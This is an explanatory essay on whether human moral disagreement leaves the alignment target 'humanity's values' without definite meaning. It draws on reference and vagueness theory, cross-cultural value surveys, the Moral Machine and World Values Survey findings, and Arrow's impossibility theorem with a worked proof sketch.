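# Does disagreement between people leave "humanity's values" without a definite meaning?

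## The phrase "humanity's values" and the argument that it is indeterminate

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend or would want. Writers in the field often describe its goal as alignment with "human values" or "humanity's values", which suggests that there is a single thing a capable enough system could discover and serve. Because people disagree about what is worth wanting, some critics conclude that the phrase refers to nothing definite. Their argument draws on two older subjects: the philosophy of language, which studies how words come to stand for things, and social choice theory, which studies how many people's preferences can be combined into one collective preference or decision.

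In everyday speech, someone can say that slavery offends against humanity's values and be understood without defining the phrase. It needs a definition when it becomes an instruction to a machine. The case that most concerns writers on the subject is a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than any person, that optimizes hard, meaning that it searches an enormous range of possible actions for the one that best achieves its goal. Such a search needs a way to compare all the options it finds, including ones nobody has ever considered. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, considers the suggestion that programmers could simply tell the system to do what is right. Its reply, which also applies to "humanity's values", is that programmers must supply a question a computer can work out, and "right" is only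 a word.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call terms like "human values" notoriously imprecise. To make them precise, researchers usually replace values with preferences, represent the preferences with numbers, and, where many people are involved, ask the AI to satisfy their "aggregate" preferences as far as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think nearly every step of this is a mistake, but their description of common practice is still useful because it shows that disagreement between people is left to the aggregation step. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* says that researchers tend to picture either a single user or all 7.8 billion people at once. Aggregation is unnecessary for a single user, but it is most of the problem for 7.8 billion people.

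### Three people and four futures

One example is enough to explain the few terms social choice theory uses for this. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about how many people should live in the far future. The philosopher Magnus Vinding points out in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* that some thinkers believe the ideal future population is zero, while many classical utilitarians want it to be very large.

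The *options* are the things under comparison, here four possible futures. In Large, the population grows enormously. In Steady, it stays near its present size. In Dwindle, people peacefully choose to have no more children. In Plague, an engineered disease kills everyone next year. A *ranking* orders the options from best to worst:

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Large | Dwindle | Steady |
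| Next | Steady | Steady | Large |
| Next | Dwindle | Large | Dwindle |
| Worst | Plague | Plague | Plague |

The three rankings together make up a *profile*, a list of every person's ranking over the same options. Shah gives the same definition in lecture slides for a University of Toronto computer science course. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns one collective ranking or choice. A familiar example is majority comparison, which places one option above another if more people prefer it. Ben and Chloe prefer Steady to Large, Ana and Chloe prefer both Steady and Large to Dwindle, and all three rank Plague last, so the collective ranking is Steady, Large, Dwindle, Plague. However, a collective preference may lack properties that every individual's preference has, according to the definition of aggregation rules in *Social Choice Theory*, from the Encyclopedia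 of Complexity and Systems Science.

A ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone prefers one option to another. A *utility function* can show this by giving each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Suppose Ana gives Large 10, Steady 4 and Dwindle 2. Ben gives Dwindle 5, Steady 4 and Large 3. Chloe gives Steady 5, Large 4 and Dwindle 1, and all three give Plague 0. A profile can list these numbers instead of rankings, and a rule that adds them up gives Large 17, Steady 13, Dwindle 8 and Plague 0. Large now comes first because Ana's number for it is so high. Adding the numbers assumes that a point on Ana's scale is worth as much as a point on Ben's. That assumption is an *interpersonal comparison*, a claim about how one person's gain compares in size with another's, and the three rankings neither support it nor rule it out.

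Both rules satisfy the *unanimity condition*, which economists call weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking. The condition places Large, Steady and Dwindle above Plague, which settles three of the six possible comparisons. It does not settle the other three, which include everything Ana, Ben and Chloe disagree about.

### Five things a critic may mean

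A critic who says that "humanity's values" has no definite meaning could be making any of five claims, which need different replies. Comparing the phrase with similar, older political phrases, such as "the will of the people" and "the national interest", helps to distinguish the claims.

The bluntest claim is that the phrase refers to nothing. On the account defended in Papineau's *Theory-Dependent Terms* (1996), a term that gets its meaning from a theory refers to whatever uniquely fits the theory's defining assumptions. If those assumptions are too strict, nothing fits them, and every positive statement that uses the term is false. "Phlogiston", the name for a substance that chemists once thought burning released, failed to refer. "The will of the people" also fails if it means a preference that every citizen holds. After a referendum splits 52 to 48, there is no such preference, and a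 minister who invokes it says something false. *Justice After Identity* (2026) comes close to this claim with the remark that individual preferences do not automatically aggregate into a coherent collective will, but "automatically" leaves open that some rule would produce one.

A definition can also be so loose that several things fit it. "The national interest" might mean national income, military security, or the prospects of the worst-off citizens. Each of these is an *admissible reading*, a way of making the phrase precise that its ordinary meaning permits. A trade agreement can serve the national interest on one reading and damage it on another. This differs from the ambiguity of a word like "bank". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates the difference with the word "child". A speaker can say that by "child" she meant "offspring", because the word already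 has that sense. But she cannot make it literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. That cut-off would be a new stipulation, though she may have good reasons for it. By the same reasoning, a programmer who writes majority comparison into a machine is stipulating a meaning for "humanity's values" rather than discovering what the phrase already meant. An imagined objector on Arbital complains that whoever picks the way of combining what people want is deciding what the AI does.

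On another view, "humanity's values" refers to one thing, an incomplete ranking. *The Specification Trap* (2025) takes from the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin the thesis that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure, so no weights between them are the correct ones. The national interest could then be a single, definite ordering with gaps in it. Peace would rank above invasion, but a freer, more dangerous country would rank neither above, below nor level with a safer, less free one. The sentence "the national interest favors more liberty over more security" would then be false, and so would its reverse, whereas if the phrase had several admissible readings, each sentence would be true on some and false on others. A machine has to act in either case. *The Specification Trap* argues that when it meets a gap, it must bring in weights after all, choose arbitrarily,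 or ask a human every time.

The phrase might instead have a definite referent that nobody knows. If "the will of the people" means the majority's vote, then it is settled once the polls close, even though nobody has counted the votes. Some philosophers treat all vagueness this way. They hold that there is a fact about whether Joe, a moderately prosperous man, is rich, even when everyone knows his exact finances and still cannot tell. The philosopher Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, finds this "beyond belief". He accepts that some facts may be impossible to learn, such as details of the interior of a black hole, but he objects that the view erases a distinction science needs, between questions whose answers cannot be known and questions that have no answer. Lorentz and Einstein, for example, agreed that nobody could verify whether two distant events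 were absolutely simultaneous, but disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify.

Field's distinction suggests a test in which we imagine a complete and accurate record of every human mind. The record would show how Ana, Ben and Chloe rank the four futures, but it is hard to see what in it would determine whether majority comparison or addition gives *the group's* values. This is evidence against a hidden referent, though not conclusive evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the cautionary example of a snake's tail, which begins where the rib cage ends, even though the question of where it begins sounds unanswerable. People who declare a matter indeterminate too early stop looking for an answer, so the critic needs to argue for indeterminacy.

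The last claim is that a single person's values may themselves be unsettled. Vinding argues that no brain holds enough information to rank the outcomes of every future moral dilemma, and that a small amount of new knowledge can reverse a person's view. Preferences can also be circular, as when someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. These problems are serious, but they would arise even for an AI that served one person, and the argument about disagreement does not depend on them. We can assume that Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a complete and settled ranking, because if "humanity's values" has no definite meaning for them, it is unlikely to have one for real people, whose values may be less settled.

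### What stays true when a phrase is indeterminate

A phrase is *indeterminate* when its meaning and the facts together leave several candidate referents, or none, so that some questions about it, though not necessarily all, have no answer. Field developed this idea in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), using an example from physics. Newton's followers spoke of a body's "mass" as a single quantity. Relativity distinguishes proper mass, which is the same at any speed, from relativistic mass, which equals the proper mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c the speed of light. According to Michael Devitt's summary in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Field held that no fact settles which of the two the Newtonians meant, and that their word partially referred to both. Philosophers call this relation partial reference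 or partial denotation.

Newtonians clearly said some true things about mass. For a thrown ball, relativistic mass and proper mass differ by less than one part in a hundred trillion, so a statement that one ball has twice the mass of another is right on either reading. Near 87 percent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is about double proper mass, and some questions about a body's "mass" have no definite answer. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives an older example of a word that worked well in the conditions where people had used it but was indeterminate outside them. Before Newton, "heavier than" did not distinguish greater mass from greater weight. The two go together almost perfectly at the Earth's surface, so speakers had no occasion to choose between them. But if the more massive of two objects is on the Moon, and weighs less there than the other does on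 Earth, there is no fact about which one those speakers would have been right to call heavier.

Supervaluation is the general method behind this sorting. Kit Fine proposes in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) that a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on every way of making it completely precise. It is false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise it is neither. This method preserves logical connections that simply adding a third value, "indefinite", would lose. For example, if a blob's color is on the border between pink and red, "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because wherever one draws the line, the blob falls on only one side of it.

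Suppose that majority comparison and addition are the only two admissible readings of "the group's values" for Ana, Ben and Chloe. "The group's values rank Plague last" is then definitely true, because it is true on both readings. "The group's values rank Steady above Large" is true on one reading and false on the other, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. "The group's values rank some option first" is definitely true, since each reading has a winner, but no option is definitely first, because the two readings have different winners. So even if there must be something humanity wants most, it doesn't follow that a clever enough machine could find it.

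### The argument in four premises

Pieces of the case against a definite referent are scattered through the literature. Assembled, they run as follows.

1. People's values differ in ways that correcting their factual errors would not remove.
2. Individuals' values fix humanity's values, if humanity has any.
3. Either no aggregation rule meets the conditions that the phrase "humanity's values" imposes, or several rules do.
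4. Where several rules do, their results differ on questions that matter.

Therefore there is no *canonical aggregate*, which would be a collective ranking that the facts and the meaning of "humanity's values" determine without any further arbitrary choice.

Disagreement alone does not make the phrase indeterminate. Vinding argues that nobody can map all human preferences onto a single goal without strongly conflicting with the values of many people, and he calls the point trivial. But this shows only that any single goal will disappoint some people. An election also goes against the wishes of many voters, and it still has a definite winner. To show that the phrase is indeterminate, the critic has to show that nothing determines which rule to use for combining people's preferences, which is the purpose of the third and fourth premises. The argument needs the first premise because the choice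 of rule would hardly matter without it. If everyone had the same strict ranking, every rule that obeys the unanimity condition would return that ranking.

Vinding's examples for the first premise are well chosen. Besides population size, he mentions whether any amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, and it is hard to name a factual discovery that would settle that. But his named examples are positions in moral philosophy, and he gives no figures for his claim that a very large number of people stand on each side. He also reports that he moved from classical to negative utilitarianism, the view that gives priority to reducing suffering, after meeting arguments he had not considered, so even values this basic can change. The premise survives because it concerns only factual errors, but a more ambitious kind of correction might resolve disagreements that correcting those errors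 would not.

The second premise is weaker than it may seem. It requires only that humanity's values could not have been different unless some person's values had been different. It does not specify how the one depends on the other, or imply that humanity has wishes of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* makes a similar remark about "social preference", which is partly a term of art and need not presuppose that groups have desires. There are two ways to reject the premise. A moral realist may say that some things are good whatever anyone wants, and that a powerful AI should aim at those. That may be right, but "humanity's values" would be a strange name for them. Others may say that values belong primarily to societies, in their institutions and shared practices, so a list of private preferences leaves them out. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*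 (2026), a review of 94 alignment papers, leans toward this second view. It treats values as core components of how societies organize themselves and criticizes the field for borrowing an economist's picture of people. This objection has some force, but it does not obviously help anyone who wants a single answer, since societies disagree too.

The argument depends most on its third premise, which excludes the one possibility that would rescue the phrase, that exactly one rule fits. Critics often support this premise by citing Arrow's theorem, a proof that no rule for ranking three or more options satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) infers from the theorem that human preferences do not in practice aggregate into anything stable or consistent. This inference is too quick, because the theorem shows that the phrase refers to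 nothing only if every condition on the list is part of what "humanity's values" means. Some plausibly are, since a rule that always copied Ana's ranking or ignored a unanimous preference would not give the group's values in any ordinary sense. Others are technical requirements that no ordinary speaker has in mind. If one of those is dropped, there are rules that satisfy the remaining conditions, usually many of them, and the critic can then argue only that the phrase has several admissible readings.

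Developers who train a language model on human feedback already adopt some way of combining judgments from people who disagree, whether or not they discuss which one to use. In this kind of training, people judge the model's outputs and a scoring function learns from their judgments. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that treats this procedure as an aggregation rule and identifies conditions under which such methods provably violate properties one would want a rule to have.

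Papineau shows why the argument also needs the fourth premise. A vague definition does no harm if every way of tightening it picks out the same thing. Nobody has settled whether having a nucleus is part of the definition of "atom", but this causes chemistry no problems because the same particles fit the word either way. Similarly, the admissible rules for defining "humanity's values" might disagree in textbook examples but agree on everything important for the actual human population. The critic must show that they disagree for the actual population too, on questions like Large against Steady and not only on pizza toppings.

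Defenders of a definite answer have challenged the argument at three points. Some appeal to overlap. They accept an incomplete ranking, made up of what people or admissible readings already share, but reject the fourth premise because they think this ranking covers the questions that matter. Others appeal to bargaining and reject the third premise. They argue that the terms people would settle for, given what each gets if talks fail, single out one way of combining their values. Others appeal to extrapolation. They grant that facts alone may not end the disagreement, and look to what people would want if they knew the facts, reasoned better and knew themselves better. The best-known version of this appeal is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed as a goal for a superintelligence.

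## How people's values differ, and which differences last

The argument's first premise is that people's values would still differ if their factual errors were corrected. Many disagreements that seem to be about values would end if both sides knew more, so they are not evidence that "humanity's values" lacks a definite meaning.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Two people who both want fewer murders may differ over the death penalty only because one believes it deters murderers and the other does not. Their disagreement is about a fact, and good enough evidence would end it. Disagreements about means are usually about facts too. If two ministers want to reduce child poverty and argue over whether cash payments or free school meals would do more, they have the same goal but predict different results.

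People sometimes care about a means for its own sake, though. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone sacrifices one person. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put three versions of it to 70,000 visitors to a website. In Switch, a man can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one worker. In Footbridge, he can stop it only by pushing a large man into its path. In both versions, participants are told that one person will die and five will live if he acts. On average across countries, 81 percent endorsed the sacrifice in Switch and 51 percent in Footbridge. People who endorse it only in Switch object to how the man would save the five in Footbridge, and someone who doesn't share that objection need not be mistaken about any fact.

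A third kind of disagreement is about how to weigh goods that everyone accepts. Two citizens may both value privacy and security but disagree about a surveillance law. They could learn how many crimes the law would prevent and still disagree about how much privacy a prevented crime is worth. They would both prefer any option that gave them more of both goods, so their rankings overlap. Rankings may overlap less when people disagree about what is good or bad in itself, as when one person thinks an animal's pain is bad in itself and another thinks it matters only if it affects human beings.

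Finally, some preferences refer to the person who has them. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a sick child, and there is one dose of medicine. Even if they agree about every fact and both accept the principle that parents should put their own children first, they rank the two outcomes in opposite orders. Philosophers call a principle like this agent-relative, because what it recommends depends on who is following it. Whether Ana and Ben share a value depends on whether one compares their principles or their rankings. An aggregation rule works on rankings, so under such a rule they disagree, and more information would not change that.

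### What people rank alike

Psychologists have looked for common values by asking people directly. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used a questionnaire on which people rate several dozen values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). The values fall into ten types. The researchers compared their main samples, which were representative, or nearly so, of 13 nations or of regions within them, with about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and 19,000 college students in 54. Benevolence (concern for the people one is close to) ranked first in all three sets. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) came next, and power came last.

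In 83 percent of the samples, the ratings correlated at 0.80 or more with this common order, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is a lot of agreement, but it leaves room for differences that could matter a great deal when values are aggregated. For example, if a nation moved achievement from sixth place to first, above benevolence, and otherwise kept the common order, its rank correlation with that order would still be 0.82. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) later compared three large collections of survey data that each measured values differently, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They too found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most.

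Anthropologists' field reports provide a different kind of evidence, because they describe what people praise and condemn. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used these reports to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of cooperative behavior as good. The researchers took a stratified random sample of 60 well-documented societies, read 3,460 paragraphs about their ethics and norms, and recorded every indication that people considered one of the behaviors good or bad. People considered the behavior good in 961 of the 962 recorded cases.

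| Behavior | Societies where reports show people thought it good (of 60) |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favors and injuries | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 |

The one exception was the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to an ethnographer, admired open theft as a display of dominance. The true figures are probably higher than those in the table, because a society missing from a row did not necessarily reject the behavior. Often no ethnographer had written about it, and for the last row the researchers counted only cases where people divided something to settle or prevent a dispute, not general praise for sharing. However, the coding also made approval easy to find, because a bare mention of "property rights" was enough.

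In a comment published alongside Curry and colleagues' paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would falsify the theory. He noted that some of his utilitarian friends deny that kinship has special moral weight, and that communities of anarchists would reject deference to superiors. He added that every culture has moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, which are hard to explain as rules of cooperation. The theory's omission of sex matters because national attitudes to sex are among those that have diverged most.

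Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by having software count words associated with each of the seven values. The differences between regions were small, but word counts are a crude measure. In paragraphs that human readers had already checked for family values, the software flagged 110 of the 138 real cases and 469 false ones. The team's spot checks are more informative, and turned up further cases of admired thieves, among Bedouin, Greek and Pashtun communities and on the Pacific island of Wogeo. They also turned up an ethnographer's report that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and have no ideal of aggressive bravery. Alfano and colleagues suggest that in such cases one cooperative value is competing with another. This explanation fits the thieves, whose neighbors admired their courage, better than it fits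 the !Kung.

Even if all seven values are universal, some of the most widespread are agent-relative, meaning that they direct each person to favor their own group or family. The coding instructions for helping one's group included going to war to defend it, and those for helping family included avenging a relative's death. Two peoples at war can value loyalty equally and want opposite outcomes because of it. Benevolence, which ranks highest in Schwartz and Bardi's ranking, raises a milder form of the same problem, since each person is close to different people.

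### The same values with different weights

Curry and colleagues could record from field reports whether a value was present, but not how strongly people held it. They had the impression that societies ranked the seven values differently. Family seemed to come before the wider group in some places and after it in others. Some societies had an overwhelming duty of revenge, while in others the wish to preserve the group's solidarity overrode that duty.

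*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) measured weights more directly, using a website that showed visitors a self-driving car about to crash and asked them to choose between two outcomes. The scenarios varied nine features, including how many people would die, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The many combinations let the team estimate how much each feature mattered by itself. Across 39.61 million decisions, the strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. Almost half a million participants also reported their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, and dividing them by any of these did not reverse any preference.

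The team then grouped 130 countries by their pattern of preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places under French influence. The clusters differ mainly in the strength of their preferences. Eastern countries favored the young much less than the others did, and Southern countries favored them more but had a much weaker preference for humans over pets. Awad and colleagues compared the clusters using standardized scores, which measure how far a country is from the average relative to the spread among countries. Such scores make even small differences visible, so the clusters are a better guide to which preferences vary between countries than to the size of the differences.

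People who share the same principles can still make opposite choices if they weigh those principles differently. Suppose people in two countries want to spare the young and to spare more lives, but a child counts for as much as two elderly people in the first country and as much as four in the second. If a car must hit either one child or three elderly people, people in the first country would want it to hit the child, and people in the second would want it to hit the elderly people.

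The trolley answers follow a similar pattern. In all 42 countries, participants endorsed the sacrifice most often in Switch and least often in Footbridge. The third version, in which the trolley takes a side track and one worker's body stops it before it reaches the five, came between them. But overall acceptance varied between countries, and was much lower in China and Japan than in the United States. The samples for both experiments were self-selected. Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of those who answered the trolley questions were young, college-educated men, so the countries may agree partly because similar kinds of internet users answered in each.

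### Four decades of the World Values Survey

Globalization offers a rough test of whether contact and wealth bring values together. Since 1981 the World Values Survey has put many of the same questions to national samples, in rounds several years apart. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analyzed answers to 40 of these questions from 406,185 people in 76 countries. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and measured how widely the averages spread in each round. The spread grew for 27 of the 40 questions, and grew most for those about tolerance and obedience. Between the first and last rounds it rose by 141 percent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 percent for whether prostitution is, 61 percent for whether euthanasia is, and 42 percent for whether obedience is an important quality in children.

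Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on that last question. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as important fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. Values can also diverge when countries move in the same direction at different speeds. Income per person in Canada and Hong Kong roughly doubled between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Over the same period, the average score for whether homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. The gap grew by half even though both populations became more accepting. It could close again if Canada's average levels off first.

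The divergence has also slowed. In a fixed set of 33 countries, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but Jackson and Medvedev found no significant difference between the 2000s and the 2010s. Neighboring countries have become more alike. Disagreement within countries seems to have grown in some and shrunk in others, with no general trend. Similar national averages don't show that people agree, because an average can hide disagreement within a country. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that India and South Africa may resemble the rest of the world only because the views of very different groups within them cancel out.

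These findings are compatible with the shared ranking of values that Schwartz and Bardi report. Their questionnaire covers abstract values, while the World Values Survey also covers particular practices. Two mothers may both put benevolence first and still respond very differently to a gay son, each convinced that hers is the loving response. The divergence counts against the idea that wealth and contact alone make values converge, but it doesn't show which of the remaining differences would last if people were better informed.

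### Disagreement among people who agree on the facts

Answers to a question such as whether divorce is justifiable can reflect several kinds of disagreement. People may have different beliefs about how divorce affects children, weigh freedom against family stability differently, or disagree about whether marriage is sacred. A better test of the first premise would be a case where people agree on the relevant facts and still judge differently.

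The philosopher Richard Brandt studied the moral views of the Hopi of Arizona in the 1940s and described them in *Hopi Ethics* (1954). Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. Adults did not object, though Brandt thought most white Americans would have. He looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference, such as that birds feel no pain or that animals are compensated in an afterlife. He found none, and concluded that the two groups had a basic difference of attitude toward animal suffering.

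If Brandt was right, this is a disagreement about what is bad in itself, and it persists even when both sides agree on the facts. In *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), Michele Moody-Adams doubts that he was in a position to know. Actions take part of their meaning from the way of life around them, so an outsider who says that Hopi children hurt birds for fun may have left out what the Hopi understand the children to be doing. Finding that two groups share a few factual beliefs does not establish that they agree about everything relevant. This is a good reason not to treat the Hopi case as proof, but it also makes it harder to defend the view that factual error explains all moral disagreement. If outsiders cannot tell when two cultures agree on the facts, they cannot show that a factual difference is what divides them.

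In *How to Argue about Disagreement* (2008), John Doris and Alexandra Plakias list explanations that would "defuse" a moral disagreement by showing that it is not fundamental. One side may have its facts wrong, reason badly, or be biased by its own interests. One of their examples is attitudes to violence in defense of honor in the United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted to killing a man who taunted him about his fiancée. Employers in the South and West responded more sympathetically than those in the North, but not when the applicant had stolen cars instead. It is hard to name a fact that only the northern employers knew and that would explain the difference.

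Nobody can rule out that a given disagreement rests on a factual mistake, since there is always another belief to check. But the critic can defend the first premise without being certain about any single case, because the premise is false only if every lasting conflict of values rests on such a mistake. That would have to include conflicts about trade-offs and about whose child gets the medicine, which is much less plausible than the claim that Brandt misunderstood the Hopi.

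Disagreement can also persist when nobody has reasoned badly. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls argued that people who reason competently and in good faith will still reach different conclusions about how to live, because the evidence is complicated, moral concepts are vague, people's experience differs, and there are often strong considerations on both sides. Philosophers call such disagreement "reasonable", a term that describes how people formed their views and leaves open whether one of the views is correct. For example, two conscientious jurors can reasonably disagree about a defendant who is in fact guilty. Reasonable disagreement about values therefore explains why a dispute might last, but it doesn't by itself show that the dispute has no answer.

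Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a more hostile kind of disagreement in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, with abortion and immigration as examples. They define radical moral disagreements as ones that persist even under conditions that favor dialogue, and in which several coherent moral frameworks can support opposing positions on the same issue. Because persistence is part of the definition, the definition is not evidence of how many real disputes fit it. The parties to these disagreements also, by definition, disagree about evidence and expertise as well as values. This makes the first premise harder to test, because the parties have to agree on whom to trust about the facts before anyone can correct their factual errors.

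### Present answers and fundamental values

Surveys record what people value now, which may differ from their fundamental values, the ones they would keep after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through. Australia's average score for whether divorce is justifiable rose from 0.45 to 0.74 between its first and latest rounds of the World Values Survey. The scores cannot show whether Australians changed their fundamental values or kept them and changed their minds about divorce. Experiments on deliberation and arguments about whether fully rational people would agree bear more directly on this question.

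Alignment researchers often don't distinguish values from preferences. Most of the papers that *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed do not define values, and the preferences used in their place can change with events. Awad and colleagues warned, for example, that opinions about self-driving cars might change once the cars had killed identifiable people. People also have no opinions about many of the choices a superintelligence would face. Vinding compares asking people today about alien states of consciousness with asking our ancestors of ten million years ago about colonizing space.

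Present agreement needs the same caution as present disagreement, because people can share a mistake. Most societies in 1700 probably accepted slavery, which people now cite as an obvious offense against humanity's values.

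## What Arrow's theorem shows about a collective ranking

For Ana, Ben and Chloe, majority comparison produced an orderly collective ranking: Steady, Large, Dwindle, Plague. It does not do this for every profile. Suppose that humanity consists of three groups of equal size, which rank the same four futures as follows:

| | Expanders | All-or-nothing | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Large | Dwindle | Steady |
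| Next | Steady | Large | Dwindle |
| Next | Dwindle | Steady | Large |
| Worst | Plague | Plague | Plague |

The expanders and the all-or-nothing group prefer Large to Steady. The expanders and the cautious prefer Steady to Dwindle. The all-or-nothing group and the cautious prefer Dwindle to Large. Each of these majorities contains two-thirds of humanity, and together they form a *majority cycle*, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Majority comparison still ranks Plague last, but it ranks no future best, because for each of the other three, two-thirds of humanity prefer a different one. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this problem in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

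Each group's own ranking is orderly, so the cycle comes from combining them. Ana, Ben and Chloe's rankings produced no cycle because the three futures they disagree about can be ordered by population size, and each of them likes a future less the further it is from their favorite. Economists call such a profile single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority comparison never cycles on a single-peaked profile with an odd number of people, and that the median person's favorite comes first. That is why Chloe's favorite, Steady, won. The all-or-nothing group breaks the pattern by liking the middle option least. This view is unusual but not foolish, since someone may think that humanity should either flourish on a vast scale or end peacefully, and that anything in between is a waste.

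### The theorem

Majority comparison is only one aggregation rule, and a critic who wants to show that "humanity's values" refers to nothing needs a result about all of them. The economist Kenneth Arrow published one in 1951. It concerns a finite group of two or more people and a list of three or more options. Each person's ranking is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of options. It is also transitive, meaning that anyone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Arrow asked which rules satisfy five conditions:

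- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- *Ordering.* The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- *Unanimity.* The collective ranking follows any strict preference that everyone shares.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how each person ranks those two against each other, whatever people think of the other options.
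- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile, regardless of what everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority comparison violates only ordering, and a rule that always copies Ana's ranking violates only non-dictatorship. Even with three people and three options, unrestricted domain requires a rule to handle 13³, or 2,197, different profiles, because each person can rank the options in 13 ways if ties are allowed.

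### Why no rule satisfies all five conditions

One of the simplest proofs of Arrow's theorem assumes a rule that meets every condition except non-dictatorship, and shows that it must have a dictator. A group of people is *decisive* if the collective ranking agrees with them whenever they all strictly prefer one option to another, no matter what everyone else wants. The whole population is decisive by the unanimity condition. The proof then narrows the decisive group to one person, who is the dictator.

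The proof begins by showing that a group with power over one pair of options has power over every pair. Suppose a group gets its way on Large over Steady when everyone outside the group wants the opposite. Now suppose its members rank Large first, Steady second and Dwindle last, while everyone else ranks Steady above both Large and Dwindle. The collective ranking then puts Large above Steady. It also puts Steady above Dwindle, because everyone does, so by transitivity it puts Large above Dwindle. The outsiders could rank Large and Dwindle either way, and by independence the collective ranking of those two options depends only on how individuals rank them against each other. The group therefore gets its way on Large over Dwindle whatever the outsiders want. Similar arguments extend its power to all the other pairs.

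The next step shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group. Divide the group into two parts, Red and Blue, and consider a profile with the same three rankings as the majority cycle:

| | Red | Blue | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Large | Steady | Dwindle |
| Next | Steady | Dwindle | Large |
| Next | Dwindle | Large | Steady |

Red and Blue both prefer Steady to Dwindle, and together they are decisive, so the collective ranking puts Steady above Dwindle. If it also puts Large above Dwindle, Red has prevailed against everyone else, because only Red prefers Large to Dwindle. If it doesn't, then Steady, which is above Dwindle, must also be above Large, and Blue has prevailed against everyone else, because only Blue prefers Steady to Large. By independence, whichever part prevailed here would prevail in every profile where people were divided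 in the same way over those two options. Its power to settle that pair then extends to every other pair, so it is decisive by itself.

Repeating the division shrinks the decisive group again. If each division splits the group roughly in half, 33 divisions are enough to get from eight billion people to one, and that person is a dictator.

### From voting rules to definitions

The political scientist William Riker applied Arrow's result to politics in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982). By populism he meant the view that laws should express the will of the people. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, by the political theorist Sean Ingham (2013), quotes Riker's verdict that populism fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty". Riker thought that voting could still remove bad officials, but that there was often no popular will for it to discover.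 His argument had some influence outside theory seminars. In *Democracy Defended*, Gerry Mackie recalls asking an expert on China about the country's student movement for democracy. The expert replied that Arrow and Riker had shown democracy to be meaningless, and that China needed a paternalistic dictatorship.

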